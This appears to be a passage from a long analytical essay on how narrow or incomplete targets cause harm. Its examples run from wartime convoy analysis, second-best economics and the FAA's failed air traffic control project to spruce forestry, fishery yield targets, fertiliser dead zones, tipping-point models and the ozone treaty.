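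Analysts met a similar problem during the war when they studied how large a convoy should be. Large convoys were slower and put more strain on ports, which favoured small ones, but ships were safer in large convoys. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, an article on a naval history site, recounts that each attack sank about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy. An attack that sank three ships would therefore destroy a tenth of a convoy of 30 but only a twentieth of a convoy of 60, and submarines found large convoys only slightly more easily. A Naval Submarine League review of a book on this research adds a geometrical reason. Merchant ships fill the interior while escorts line the perimeter, and doubling the area lengthens the perimeter by only about 41 per cent.

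The share of ships lost is still an incomplete target, because a navy can reduce losses by sailing less often. The naval analysis *ASW PART II* describes anti-submarine warfare as only a means of keeping the ocean usable for transport. In an invented example, a ship in small convoys makes ten crossings a year with a 3 per cent risk of sinking on each, and a ship in large convoys makes nine with a 1.5 per cent risk. Over one year the small convoys deliver slightly more, about 8.5 cargoes for each ship that started the year, compared with 8.4 for the large convoys. But only 74 per cent of the ships in small convoys survive the year, compared with 87 per cent in large convoys, so the large convoys deliver more over two years. The right convoy size therefore depends on how long the war will last, which an escort commander would not normally have to consider.

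In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) accepts that analysts have to cut problems down to a workable size and need not solve the whole war at once. They can do this usefully if the local criterion is consistent with the aims above it. But to find such a criterion they may have to examine those aims too, so Hitch argues that an analyst may often be unable to contribute at a low level without also contributing at a high one.

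Watts describes a case where this worked. In the early 1950s the Air Force asked RAND where to put overseas bases for its nuclear bombers, which seemed to be a question about factors such as terrain and climate. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues came to judge each plan mainly by whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to strike back, and at what cost. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases only to refuel them on the ground. The Air Force agreed, and a RAND colleague estimated that this saved a billion dollars in planned construction. The study was still a sub-optimisation, because it took the planned bomber force as given. No war ever tested the scheme, so the case for calling it a success rests on the saving and the quality of the reasoning.

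### Two repairs that do harm on their own

*Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* quotes Hitch's view that economic theory was the only discipline to have explored how lower and higher levels of sub-optimisation relate. The best-known result of that kind is the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. In a standard economic model, the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once, for example that no firm has a monopoly and that polluters pay for the damage they do. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one condition fails and nobody can restore it, the best attainable outcome may break the others as well.

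In a small example, a market has two faults, a monopoly and unpriced pollution. Buyers pay 10 − *Q* per unit when *Q* units are on sale. Each unit costs 2 to produce and causes 4 in pollution damage, for which the producer pays nothing. Social surplus is the units' value to buyers minus production costs and pollution damage. It equals 4*Q* − *Q*²/2, which is highest at *Q* = 4.

A monopolist selling *Q* units earns (10 − *Q*)*Q* in revenue, so one more unit adds roughly 10 − 2*Q*. At 4 units, this equals the production cost of 2 a unit, and producing more would no longer raise profit. The monopolist restricts output only to keep the price up, but 4 units happens to be exactly the best quantity once the pollution damage is counted. Under competition, the price would fall to the cost of production, and a tax of 4 a unit would add the damage to that cost.

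| Policy | Units | Price | Buyers' gain | Profit | Tax revenue | Damage | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| End the monopoly | 8 | 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Tax the pollution | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Do both | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

Suppose a competition authority handles monopolies and an environment agency handles pollution. Acting alone, each can meet its own target perfectly and make society worse off. If both act, surplus only returns to 8, but the 16 that went to the monopolist as profit now goes to the treasury, which could use it to compensate the people who suffer the pollution.

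The result depends on the size of the damage. Ending the monopoly alone raises social surplus if the damage is below 2 a unit. With damage of 1 a unit, for example, surplus rises from 20 to 24. Taxing the pollution alone, at the full rate of damage, raises surplus if the damage is above about 5.3. Between 2 and 5.3, either repair alone reduces surplus. A reformer therefore has to know how one fault affects another before assuming that a partial repair is an improvement, but the theory gives no general reason to leave faults alone.

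The example also counts against the simplest form of the single-target explanation. The two agencies' targets together cover everything that matters in this small economy, but harm still follows when only one agency acts, because its target omits what the other looks after. Adding targets doesn't remove the problem unless somebody also coordinates them. The same difficulty arises when governments set separate targets for linked environmental threats.

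### A rule for each situation

A manual can tell staff what to do in each situation without giving them a target to maximise, but there can be too many situations to cover. Twenty yes-or-no conditions (is the pump running, is the reserve tank full, and so on) can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. Someone writing one rule a minute, day and night, would need about two years to cover them all. Thirty conditions can combine in more than a billion ways, which would take about 2,000 years. The number of combinations grows just as fast for people who write rules for AI systems.

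This count overstates the difficulty, because many situations call for the same response. If the twenty conditions are alarms, the single rule "shut down if any alarm sounds" covers 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 combinations. The number of different responses required is a more useful measure.

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby built his *law of requisite variety* on that number. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, express the law in terms of a system's behaviour, *X*, and the state of its environment, *Y*. Two states of the environment count separately only if they need different responses. An effective system cannot use the same behaviour for two of these states, so it must have at least as many behaviours as there are states. In information theory, the requirement is *H*(*Y*|*X*) = 0, meaning that anyone who knew the system's behaviour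 could work out the state of the environment. Therefore *H*(*X*) ≥ *H*(*Y*), where *H* is the average amount of information, in bits, needed to specify the behaviour or the state.

Having enough variety is necessary for control but not sufficient. A heating switch with two positions has enough variety to deal with a room that is either warm or cold, but it will fail if it is wired the wrong way round. The law also applies only once someone has chosen a goal, and the goal affects how much variety is needed. An owner who wants only to stop the pipes freezing needs fewer responses from the heating than one who wants every room at its own temperature.

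Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam extend the law to systems with many components. Two rooms that need heat independently have four possible states, but a pair of thermostats that always switch on together has only two, so it cannot serve both rooms however good each thermostat is. Similarly, an education policy set entirely at national level will fail towns whose needs differ. In other cases, splitting control is a mistake. If each city sets its own policy towards a company that operates in all of them, no city can deal with the company effectively.

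Under the *multi-scale law*, a system needs at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale, where a larger scale means more components acting together. The law matters because complexity at one scale comes at the expense of complexity at another. An on-off switch whose settings are equally likely carries one bit. Two independent switches have two bits at the scale of a single switch and none at the scale of the pair. Linking them leaves one bit at each scale. The total is two bits in both cases, so coordinating the parts takes away some of their freedom.

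The law therefore rules out some ways of dividing a system, but it is not a general argument for central control. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that these measures can prove that a system does not match its environment, but cannot prove that it does. Anyone applying the law to a real government would also have to make a value judgement about which local differences deserve different policies.

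### How much testing can cover

Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist at the New England Complex Systems Institute, argues that testing a system to find missing rules has much the same limit as trying to foresee every situation. In *The Limits of Phenomenology*, Bar-Yam (2013) supposes that it takes *I*<sub>C</sub> bits to specify the conditions that affect a system and *I*<sub>A</sub> bits to specify its response. A complete record of the system's responses then takes *I*<sub>A</sub> × 2<sup>*I*<sub>C</sub></sup> bits, because it needs an entry for each combination of conditions.

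In the simplest medical trial, patients either receive a drug or don't and are either cured or not, so each patient's record takes two bits. Suppose the doctors also want to know how the drug works for every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as pregnancy, heart disease or the use of another medicine. They now need 2,048 groups of patients, and with 100 in each group the trial needs 204,800 people.

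A computer chip with 200 inputs has about 10⁶⁰ possible input combinations. Bar-Yam notes that errors turned up in several Intel processors in the 1990s despite extensive testing, at a time when the socket for Pentium chips had 273 pins. He reports that chip designers overcame the problem by building chips from modules with fewer inputs, testing each module, and making the connections between modules testable too. If a 200-input chip divides cleanly into ten modules with 20 inputs each, testing every module completely takes about 10.5 million tests instead of 10⁶⁰. But Bar-Yam adds that engineers cannot readily divide every system in this way, and he does not estimate how many they can.

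The formula also applies only if the tester ignores how the system works inside and assumes no pattern in its behaviour. An engineer who understands how a circuit adds numbers does not need to try every sum. Bar-Yam agrees, and his main conclusion is that complex systems make theory more necessary, because a model can predict responses that nobody has observed. Tests then check the model at a few points, but it may still be wrong somewhere between them, which is the object limit that Carissimo and Korecki describe.

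### The Advanced Automation System

Both sides of this dispute use a failed attempt to modernise US air traffic control as an example. *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, by Hilburn, Squires and colleagues, describes the project in an online guide to systems engineering, the discipline of planning and coordinating large technical projects. In 1982 the FAA, which runs air traffic control, proposed to replace the computers, software and controllers' workstations at airport towers and at the centres that guide aircraft between airports. It expected to pay $2.5 billion and finish in 1996.

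The forecast total cost was $4.8 billion by 1988 and $5.9 billion by late 1993. It then rose to as much as $7 billion, with key segments up to eight years late. In 1994 the FAA terminated some parts of the project, restructured others and moved the rest into smaller programmes. *Making Things Work* (Bar-Yam, 2004) puts the effort at 12 years and the cost at $3–6 billion.

Bar-Yam's general explanation for such failures is that the systems are too complex to plan. *About engineering complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2005) argues that design teams must keep communicating because the components depend on one another, and that this limits how complex a system they can build by dividing it into parts. The number of pairs of teams that may need to talk rises from 45 with ten teams to 4,950 with a hundred.

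Hilburn and colleagues blame poor practice instead. IBM, which built the system, based its cost estimates on inappropriate data, and project managers routinely ignored them. Programmers skipped or shortened tests, then wrote new software assuming the old software worked. The FAA also demanded 99.99999 per cent reliability, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. It made more than 500 changes to the requirements for one key component in 1990 alone, and programmers had to rewrite 150,000 lines of code at a cost of $242 million.

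The skipped tests and neglected estimates favour the second explanation, because the system's complexity did not force anyone to ignore an estimate. The changes to the requirements could support either explanation. Analysts found that the project had given too little thought to users' expectations, so better preparation might have prevented many of the changes. But controllers may not have been able to say what they needed from a new workstation until they had used one. The two explanations also overlap, since Hilburn and colleagues list the complexity of the system's architecture among the things the project handled badly.

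A single failed project cannot show whether bad management or complexity was to blame, because almost any failed project involves both. A fair test would compare well-run and badly run projects of similar complexity. If the well-run ones mostly succeeded, the management explanation would be right at that level of complexity, but if both kinds failed at similar rates, Bar-Yam would be right. The FAA responded to the failure by breaking the programme into more manageable pieces, which is itself a form of decomposition.

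### When dividing the work succeeds

The best counterargument to Bar-Yam comes from an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*. Their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. Simon's example is a building whose rooms have thick walls but are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly among the cubicles in a room and slowly between rooms. An engineer can study each room alone over an hour. Over a day, the rooms affect one another, but the engineer needs to know only each room's average temperature.

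Simon also thought that complex things are more likely to arise if they have this structure. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. One assembles each watch as a single piece, which falls apart whenever he puts it down unfinished. The other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added, the first finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while the second finishes about nine in ten of the ten-part units he starts.

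When the links between parts are weak, optimising each part separately also does little harm to the whole. Suppose two workshops choose outputs *x* and *y*. They earn 2*x* − *x*² and 2*y* − *y*², and their fumes do total damage of 2*kxy*, where *k* is the strength of the link between them. If each workshop ignores the damage, both choose an output of 1.

| Strength of link, *k* | Joint value if each workshop decides alone | Best joint value | Charge per unit of output that gives the best value |
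|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ignoring the link loses about 1 per cent of the best value at *k* = 0.1 and all of it at *k* = 1. The loss is 2*k*²/(1 + *k*), so halving *k* when the link is weak cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. A manager with many weakly linked departments can therefore let them decide separately, provided the small losses do not add up to a large one.

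Even when the links are strong, division can still work if something carries the effects from one part to another. In the last row, a charge of 1 per unit leads each workshop to produce 0.5, the best output, though each considers only its own accounts. McKean saw the same possibility in the US Navy's practice of charging other military units for clothing, printing and sea transport instead of providing them free. But a price helps only where saving money locally also serves the higher aim. A soldier who buys his uniforms from an allowance has a reason to look after them, but McKean thought that soldiers who also bought rifles and grenades from the allowance might make choices that suited the Defense Department rather badly.

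In engineering, a fixed interface, like a price, can reduce how much each designer needs to know about the rest of the system. The designer of one chip module needs to know which signals the next module will send and accept, but not how it works inside. Designers can then make most decisions within a single module, as long as nothing important passes between modules outside the agreed signals. Heat or electrical interference could pass between them, and designers would not learn of it from an interface that covered only signals.

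Decomposition is therefore sound when links are weak, or when they are strong but known and someone can put a price on them or define them in an interface. Bar-Yam's argument is stronger when the links are strong and unknown, or change as people use the system. A link that is weak this year may also do serious damage over fifty. In the timber wood, an annual plan can ignore how clearing dead trees affects the soil with hardly any loss, but a plan for the next three generations of trees has to include it.

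### Letting designs compete

In *When systems engineering fails*, Bar-Yam (2003) would keep conventional methods for projects that are not too complex. For the others, he proposes replacing most central planning with an approach modelled on biological evolution and market economies. Several groups would build different versions at the same time, try them in the field and compete to have theirs adopted.

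Letting people choose between designs they have tried has an advantage over a written target, because their choice can reflect parts of the true goal that they could not have listed in advance. Air traffic controllers who try two workstations may reject one because it tires their eyes or hides an aircraft behind a menu, though nobody had thought to mention either fault in the specification. This method therefore partly answers the incomplete-target explanation.

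But it doesn't avoid choosing a target, because somebody has to decide which version wins. If airport managers decide, versions that handle more flights may spread. If controllers decide, the versions they find comfortable to use may spread instead. Whatever the winners have in common becomes the target, even if nobody has written it down. People who live under the flight paths take no part in either choice, so the noise they hear remains an externality. Competing designs can also harm whatever the selection leaves out, which is how Schmachtenberger's competing firms do damage without sharing an objective.

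Field trials are good at revealing common faults, because the conditions that arise most often get the most testing, but they are much less practical for ruling out rare disasters. To be 95 per cent confident that a system causes an accident on fewer than one flight in ten million, a tester needs about 30 million flights without an accident, and each competing version needs its own 30 million. The alternative is to rely on a model of how the system fails, and Bar-Yam's own argument about testing leads to the same conclusion.

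## Ecological evidence: forests, fisheries and fertiliser

### The spruce forests of Germany

The timber wood of the earlier sections has a real counterpart in scientific forestry, the management of woodland by measurement and calculation, which officials in Prussia and Saxony invented in the late eighteenth century. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 book about why large planned schemes fail, uses it to show what a narrow target leaves out. European rulers already saw forests mainly as a source of revenue. Scott says he is exaggerating "only slightly" when he reduces their interest to one number, the yearly income from timber.

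The revenue figure omitted nearly everything else people took from the trees, such as leaves for fodder and thatch, kindling, bark for tanning and sap for resin. It also omitted most of the birds, insects and plants. Scott mentions one exception in a footnote, which is that rulers protected the habitat of deer and boar because they liked to hunt. Something outside the revenue figure could therefore survive if a powerful person wanted it.

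Foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of a single conifer, often Norway spruce, all of the same age. They could then predict harvests decades ahead, and the first generation of trees grew very well. Clearing the mixed woods directly harmed wildlife. *The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) quotes Scott's description of how German foresters tried to repair the damage. They hung nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees, raised ant colonies that schoolchildren tended, and reintroduced several species of spider. They called this "forest hygiene" and continued to plant only one species of tree.

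The damage to the timber itself appeared much later. Scott cites Richard Plochmann, a German forester who wrote in 1968 that it took about a century to show clearly. A spruce may stand for 80 years or more before felling, and the first crop could live on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, so the decline appeared in the second crop. Plochmann estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

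Foresters removed the hollow trees on purpose, but the decline in timber is less certain. Scott takes his history largely from one essay by the historian Henry Lowood, and says he is using it as a metaphor for how powerful institutions work. Villagers had already been grazing animals in the older woods and raking up fallen leaves for bedding, which also takes nutrients out of the soil. Officials justified the new methods by citing a shortage of wood, though historians such as Joachim Radkau have questioned how serious it was.

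Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported in 2014 that spruce and beech stands on long-running research plots in central Europe were adding 10 to 30 per cent more volume a year than comparable stands had in 1960. They suggested longer growing seasons and nitrogen from the air as causes. These records are evidence against the idea that planted forests just kept declining, but they don't refute Plochmann, because pure spruce may still have grown worse than it would have on healthier soil.

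Scott argues that simplification leads to full disaster only when combined with an uncritical faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. He regards simplification without these conditions as an ordinary tool of government that people's welfare depends on.

### Maximum sustainable yield

Fisheries managers chose a target meant to protect fish stocks, the *maximum sustainable yield* (MSY), which is the largest catch that a stock can supply year after year. In the standard model, a stock of *N* tonnes grows by *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) tonnes a year, where *K* is the size of the stock before anyone fishes it and *r* is its growth rate when fish are few. A very small stock grows slowly because it has few parents, and a stock close to *K* grows slowly because food is short. Growth is greatest, at *rK*/4 tonnes a year, when *N* = *K*/2. If *K* is 1 million tonnes and *r*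 is 0.4, a fleet can take 100,000 tonnes a year indefinitely from a stock of 500,000 tonnes.

Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace the formulation of maximum sustainable yield (MSY) to the 1930s and its heyday to the 1950s. It gave fishery managers a scientific figure to aim at. According to Healey (1984), managers saw their job as keeping the stock productive, and assumed that this would mostly be enough to achieve other goals, such as providing jobs and helping isolated coastal communities survive.

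By the 1970s, biologists had begun to object to maximum sustained yield (MSY) as a target. In *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, Gulland and Boerema warned that sustainable yield was not an adequate guide where the biology was complex, and defined several other quantities for stocks that did not fit the simple model. The Canadian biologist Peter Larkin went further in a 1976 keynote address to the American Fisheries Society, published the next year as *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*. He complained that the concept recommended catches that were too high and gave no guidance on how to share them. He also warned that fishing several populations together at the best overall rate could wipe out the less productive ones. In a memorandum, NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, agreed with him that managing strictly for MSY was outdated.

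A small calculation shows how that can happen. Two fish stocks, A and B, swim together, and each would weigh 100,000 tonnes if nobody fished. The fleet cannot tell them apart, so it takes the same share of both. B has a growth rate of 0.2.

| Growth rate of A | Share caught each year for the largest total catch | Total catch (tonnes) | A remaining (tonnes) | B remaining (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
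| 0.4 | 13% | 13,300 | 67,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

Suppose a hatchery doubles A's growth rate from 0.4 to 0.8. The fleet could then take 16 per cent of each stock a year, landing 16,000 tonnes and keeping B alive. The largest sustainable catch is 20,000 tonnes a year, but taking that much eliminates B. The managers' figures are correct, and B is lost only because the target is total tonnage, regardless of how many stocks supply it.

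C. S. Holling's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996) reports a similar pattern in salmon on the west coast of North America. Hatcheries quickly made catches larger and more predictable. Fishermen invested more and fished harder, and a growing number of the less productive wild stocks died out locally. The industry was left depending on a few hatchery-supported stocks, whose productivity then began to fall as ocean conditions changed.

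The harm done by setting a catch limit too high also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose managers of the stock of 1 million tonnes set a fixed quota of 110,000 tonnes, which is 10 per cent too high. A stock that starts at 500,000 tonnes falls to about 385,000 in ten years and to nothing in roughly another ten, though the fleet lands its full quota almost until the end. Now suppose managers let the fleet take a fixed share of the stock and make the same 10 per cent error, setting the share at 22 per cent when the ideal is 20. The stock settles at 450,000 tonnes and the catch at 99,000, which is 1 per cent below the maximum sustainable catch.

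### Northern cod

The target was not the main problem in the Newfoundland and Labrador cod fishery, though writers often cite the fishery as the classic failure of sustainable yield. Foreign trawlers had driven catches to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and Canada took control of waters out to 200 miles in 1977. It then aimed to catch roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year, a more cautious target than maximum sustainable yield.

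Scientists greatly overestimated how many cod there were. They relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high because crews got better at finding the places where the remaining cod gathered. The catch rate had been a reasonable proxy for the size of the stock, but it stopped being one when managers most needed an accurate estimate. A share rule can work despite small errors in the estimate, but not errors this large. In the model above, if the true stock is half the estimate, a fleet that means to take 20 per cent of the stock takes 40 per cent, and the stock eventually disappears.

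Ministers then rejected advice to cut the catch as far as the target required. The scientists' revised figures for 1989 implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and did not formally end the moratorium until 2024. Researchers still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse, though few doubt that overfishing was a major cause.

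The collapse of northern cod is rather weak evidence for the argument about side effects, because the target was meant to preserve the cod stock itself. It is also a poor argument for adding targets. Ministers had two aims, a healthy stock and employment, and protecting employment in the short term helped to destroy both.

### Synthetic nitrogen

For fertiliser, the target is the amount of food a hectare can produce. Plants need nitrogen, but most cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to turn this gas into ammonia, and Carl Bosch developed his method into an industrial process. By common estimates, crops grown with synthetic nitrogen feed nearly half of the people now alive. The Consilience Project, which uses fertiliser as its main case study of unintended harm, acknowledges that the invention allowed a large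 increase in food and therefore in population.

Farmers spread more than 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year, and crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that reaches the fields. Rain washes some of the rest into rivers and then the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die they sink, and the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen in the deep water. Animals that cannot swim away suffocate. Scientists have identified more than 400 of these coastal dead zones, and the one in the Gulf of Mexico covers well over 10,000 square kilometres in a typical summer.

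Microbes in the soil convert another part of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. As a rule of thumb, about 1 per cent of the nitrogen a farmer applies leaves the field directly in this way. Applying 100 kilograms of nitrogen therefore releases about 1.6 kilograms of nitrous oxide, which warms the climate as much over a century as 430 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

Use of synthetic nitrogen grew rapidly after the Second World War. Researchers first recorded low oxygen in the Gulf in the early 1970s and began mapping the dead zone regularly in 1985. Nitrate can take decades to travel through groundwater, so a river may stay polluted long after farmers upstream have cut back on fertiliser.

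The chemistry makes the general link between fertiliser and dead zones more secure than the equivalent link in the German forests. Dividing the blame for a particular dead zone is harder, because manure and sewage also carry nitrogen, and algae need phosphorus as well. In 1973 the Canadian ecologist David Schindler and his colleagues divided a small lake in Ontario with a curtain. They added carbon and nitrogen to both halves but phosphorus to only one, and only that half turned green with algae. Nitrogen matters more in many coastal waters, but a policy that dealt with nitrogen alone could leave some lakes with just as much algae.

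Without synthetic nitrogen, people would have had less food, or would have ploughed up much more forest and grassland to grow the same amount, so the damage does not show that pursuing yield was a mistake. A fairer question is how much nitrogen to apply. The first kilograms on a poor field raise the harvest a great deal, while the last add little grain and mostly escape. Farmers have some reason to limit what they apply because they pay for the fertiliser, but they do not pay for the fish it kills downstream, so they apply more than is good for everyone else. This is a clear case of the incomplete-target explanation, which suggests charging for or limiting the nitrogen that escapes.

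### Why steady yields can make a system fragile

Holling and Meffe (1996) describe a more general mechanism, which they call the pathology of natural resource management. Managers suppress natural variation to get a steady yield. The yield rises, but the ecosystem becomes less able to absorb shocks. When it begins to fail, the managers respond with more control.

The explanation depends on two meanings of resilience, which Holling sets out in his own 1996 chapter. *Engineering resilience* is how strongly a system resists disturbance and how fast it returns to its usual state. *Ecological resilience* is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. A manager can improve a system's engineering resilience while damaging its ecological resilience.

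Holling's clearest example is the dry grassland of east and south Africa. Herds of wild animals used to graze it intensely for short periods and then move on. Some of the grasses have deep roots and survive both grazing and drought. Others grow faster and taste better, but die in a drought because most of their tissue is above the ground. The fast-growing grasses spread between the herds' visits, and each visit set them back, so both kinds survived. Ranchers replaced this pattern with cattle at a constant, moderate density. The fast-growing grasses then always had the advantage, and the land became more productive for a time. When drought came, too few deep-rooted grasses remained to hold soil and water, and woody shrubs could take over.

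Successful pest control in eastern Canada also changed the economy. During the 1950s and 1960s, foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers. The spraying kept trees alive and protected the pulp and paper industry, which built more mills. But it left moderate infestations and partly protected foliage over larger and more uniform areas of forest, and Holling thought this put the forest at risk of a worse outbreak than any before. By then the mills depended on continued spraying. Cox calls this stage *lock-in* and gives the German nesting boxes as another example of treating symptoms while keeping the practice that causes them.

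Holling considered warm-blooded animals as a counterexample, because they thrive while keeping their temperature almost constant. He compared the ranges of body temperature that animals can survive: about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals, 30°C for cold-blooded water animals and 20°C for birds and mammals. He concluded that reducing variation "inevitably" reduces resilience in the part of the system being regulated.

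The word is too strong for a comparison of three groups that differ in many other ways. The last part of his conclusion is also more important than it looks. A mammal tolerates less change in its own temperature than a lizard does, but its steady temperature lets it stay active on a frosty night when a lizard cannot. Tight control of one quantity can therefore make the whole animal more robust to its surroundings. Holling and Meffe accordingly limit their recommendation, which they call a golden rule, to retaining "critical types and ranges of natural variation", and they leave managers to work out which types are critical.

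Cox points out a second weakness, which is that Holling and Scott both assume that whatever managers leave out of the target will suffer. If the target depends on the omitted thing, pursuing the target may protect it. The US Endangered Species Act relies on this idea, because protecting one species usually means protecting the habitat it shares with many others. Ecologists have argued for decades about how well this works. Cox also rejects the inference that less control would always be better, since fishermen with no common rules can exhaust a stock even without a central planner, which would be an example of the no-target explanation.

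These case histories, like The Consilience Project's list of harmful inventions, are selected for failure. Historians are more likely to study a collapsed fishery than an uneventful plantation, so the cases cannot show how often management fails. They also lack a comparison. To know what spraying did to the Canadian forest, an ecologist would need a similar unsprayed forest where budworm was just as common. Schindler's divided lake provided such a comparison, but few ecosystems are small enough to divide.

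### When the score already includes the collapse

If side effects arose only because the target left something out, a manager whose target included the damage from collapse would avoid collapse. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) tested this in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, using a model with a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system changes state and does not readily return.

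The environment in the model is either prosperous or degraded. Each year a manager puts high or low pressure on it. In the prosperous state, low pressure earns a reward of *r*<sub>l</sub> and carries no risk. High pressure earns a larger reward, *r*<sub>h</sub>, but has a probability *δ* of tipping the environment into the degraded state, where it earns nothing. From there, low pressure gives a probability *ρ* of recovery each year. Under the *cautious policy* the manager always uses low pressure, and under the *risky policy* the manager uses high pressure whenever the environment is prosperous.

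Economic optimisation here means maximising the total of all future rewards, with each year's reward counting *γ* times as much as the previous year's. Starting from prosperity, and scaled so that a constant reward is worth its own yearly amount, the cautious policy is worth *r*<sub>l</sub>. The risky policy is worth

*r*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *δ*)(1 − (1 − *ρ*)*γ*) / (1 − (1 − *δ* − *ρ*)*γ*).

Barfuss and colleagues assume that an overused fishery typically collapses after about 20 years and recovers after 50, while farmland degrades after about 100 years and recovers after 300. The table shows the formula's results for these times, with *r*<sub>h</sub> = 1 and *r*<sub>l</sub> = 0.5.

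| System | Cautious policy | Risky policy, *γ* = 0.95 | Risky policy, *γ* = 0.99 | Risky policy, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Farmland | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

A manager who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would take the risk in both systems. At 1 per cent, the manager would protect the fishery but still degrade the farmland, because the damage is so distant that even light discounting makes it look small. The score includes the collapse, and the harm comes from how little weight it gives to people who live a century later. German foresters who planted spruce on an 80-year cycle faced the same difficulty.

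Even a manager who does not discount the future can knowingly accept an occasional collapse. If a system collapses with a probability of 0.05 a year but recovers with a probability of 0.2, the risky policy is worth 0.76 to such a manager.

Barfuss and colleagues compare optimisation with two other standards. They call a policy *sustainable* if every state it eventually visits is worth at least some minimum, and *safe* if it eventually keeps the environment in the prosperous state. When they varied all the parameters evenly, the three standards agreed in about 45 per cent of the parameter space. Where they disagreed, the most common result was an economically optimal policy that was neither sustainable nor safe. Farmland very probably belongs in that group. The fishery results were unclear. For the climate, the optimal policy was cautious if high emissions would cause a collapse within about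 20 years, but tended to be risky if the collapse would take 50 years or more.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Better to be safe than sorry?*, a summary for general readers, reports that profit-maximising approaches are "most likely" to harm people or the environment. The model doesn't show how likely such harm is in the real world, because the count gives every combination of parameters equal weight and real ecosystems may not be spread so evenly. The definition of safety also allows no risk, so the risky policy fails however unlikely a collapse is. Jonathan Donges, one of the researchers, says in the same summary that the safe choice is not always the best one. For example, ending fossil fuel use too abruptly could raise food and energy prices and slow the reduction of poverty. For policy advice, he and his colleagues suggest maximising welfare only among policies that are both safe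 and sustainable, which keeps a single score but limits the policies it can recommend.

### Linked threats and the ozone layer

Governments usually set separate targets for protecting the climate, wildlife and fisheries. Fisher, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainability*, argue that this approach fails when the threats to them affect one another. Their main examples are the limit of 1.5°C on global warming and the plan to conserve 30 per cent of the planet's area by 2030. A country might plant fast-growing trees on species-rich grassland to store carbon, which would help meet the first target but harm the wildlife the second is meant to protect. The competition authority and the environment agency in the previous section faced the same difficulty, but here more agencies are involved and they know less about how their policies interact.

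The objection depends on links between threats, so it gives no reason to reject a single target for a threat that is independent of the others. Fisher and colleagues grant that targets with several dimensions and more adaptive management have improved matters somewhat. But they want governments to analyse the whole network of threats and aim for good outcomes across it, with more attention to human culture. They do not test this proposal by comparing places that used separate targets with places that managed the whole network. It also has a practical drawback, because voters can see whether a government has protected 30 per cent of its land but would find it much harder to judge whether it has improved outcomes across a network of threats.

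The phase-out of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, is the best environmental success of a narrow target. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and later added other substances. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and adds up the results within each group, so countries have only a few totals to reduce. They have eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled substances. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

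Few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes, so people could protect the ozone layer without giving up refrigeration, and the theorem about a shared budget did not apply. But ozone loss was not independent of other environmental problems. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the phase-out still slowed global warming overall, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to the substitutes. Nitrous oxide, much of it from fertilised fields, also destroys ozone, and the treaty does not control it. A single target can therefore succeed without such independence. Here it was enough that the target addressed the main cause, that the side effects were smaller than the gain, and that governments could revise the list of controlled substances.

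Several fisheries have also recovered under numerical limits. US law has required managers to rebuild overfished stocks since 1996, and Congress added a requirement for annual catch limits in 2006. Managers have rebuilt about 50 stocks since 2000. They generally count a stock as rebuilt when it is large enough to produce its maximum sustainable yield, the concept that Larkin wanted to abandon. Most regional fisheries bodies have also adopted maximum sustainable yield, as Tsikliras and Froese note.

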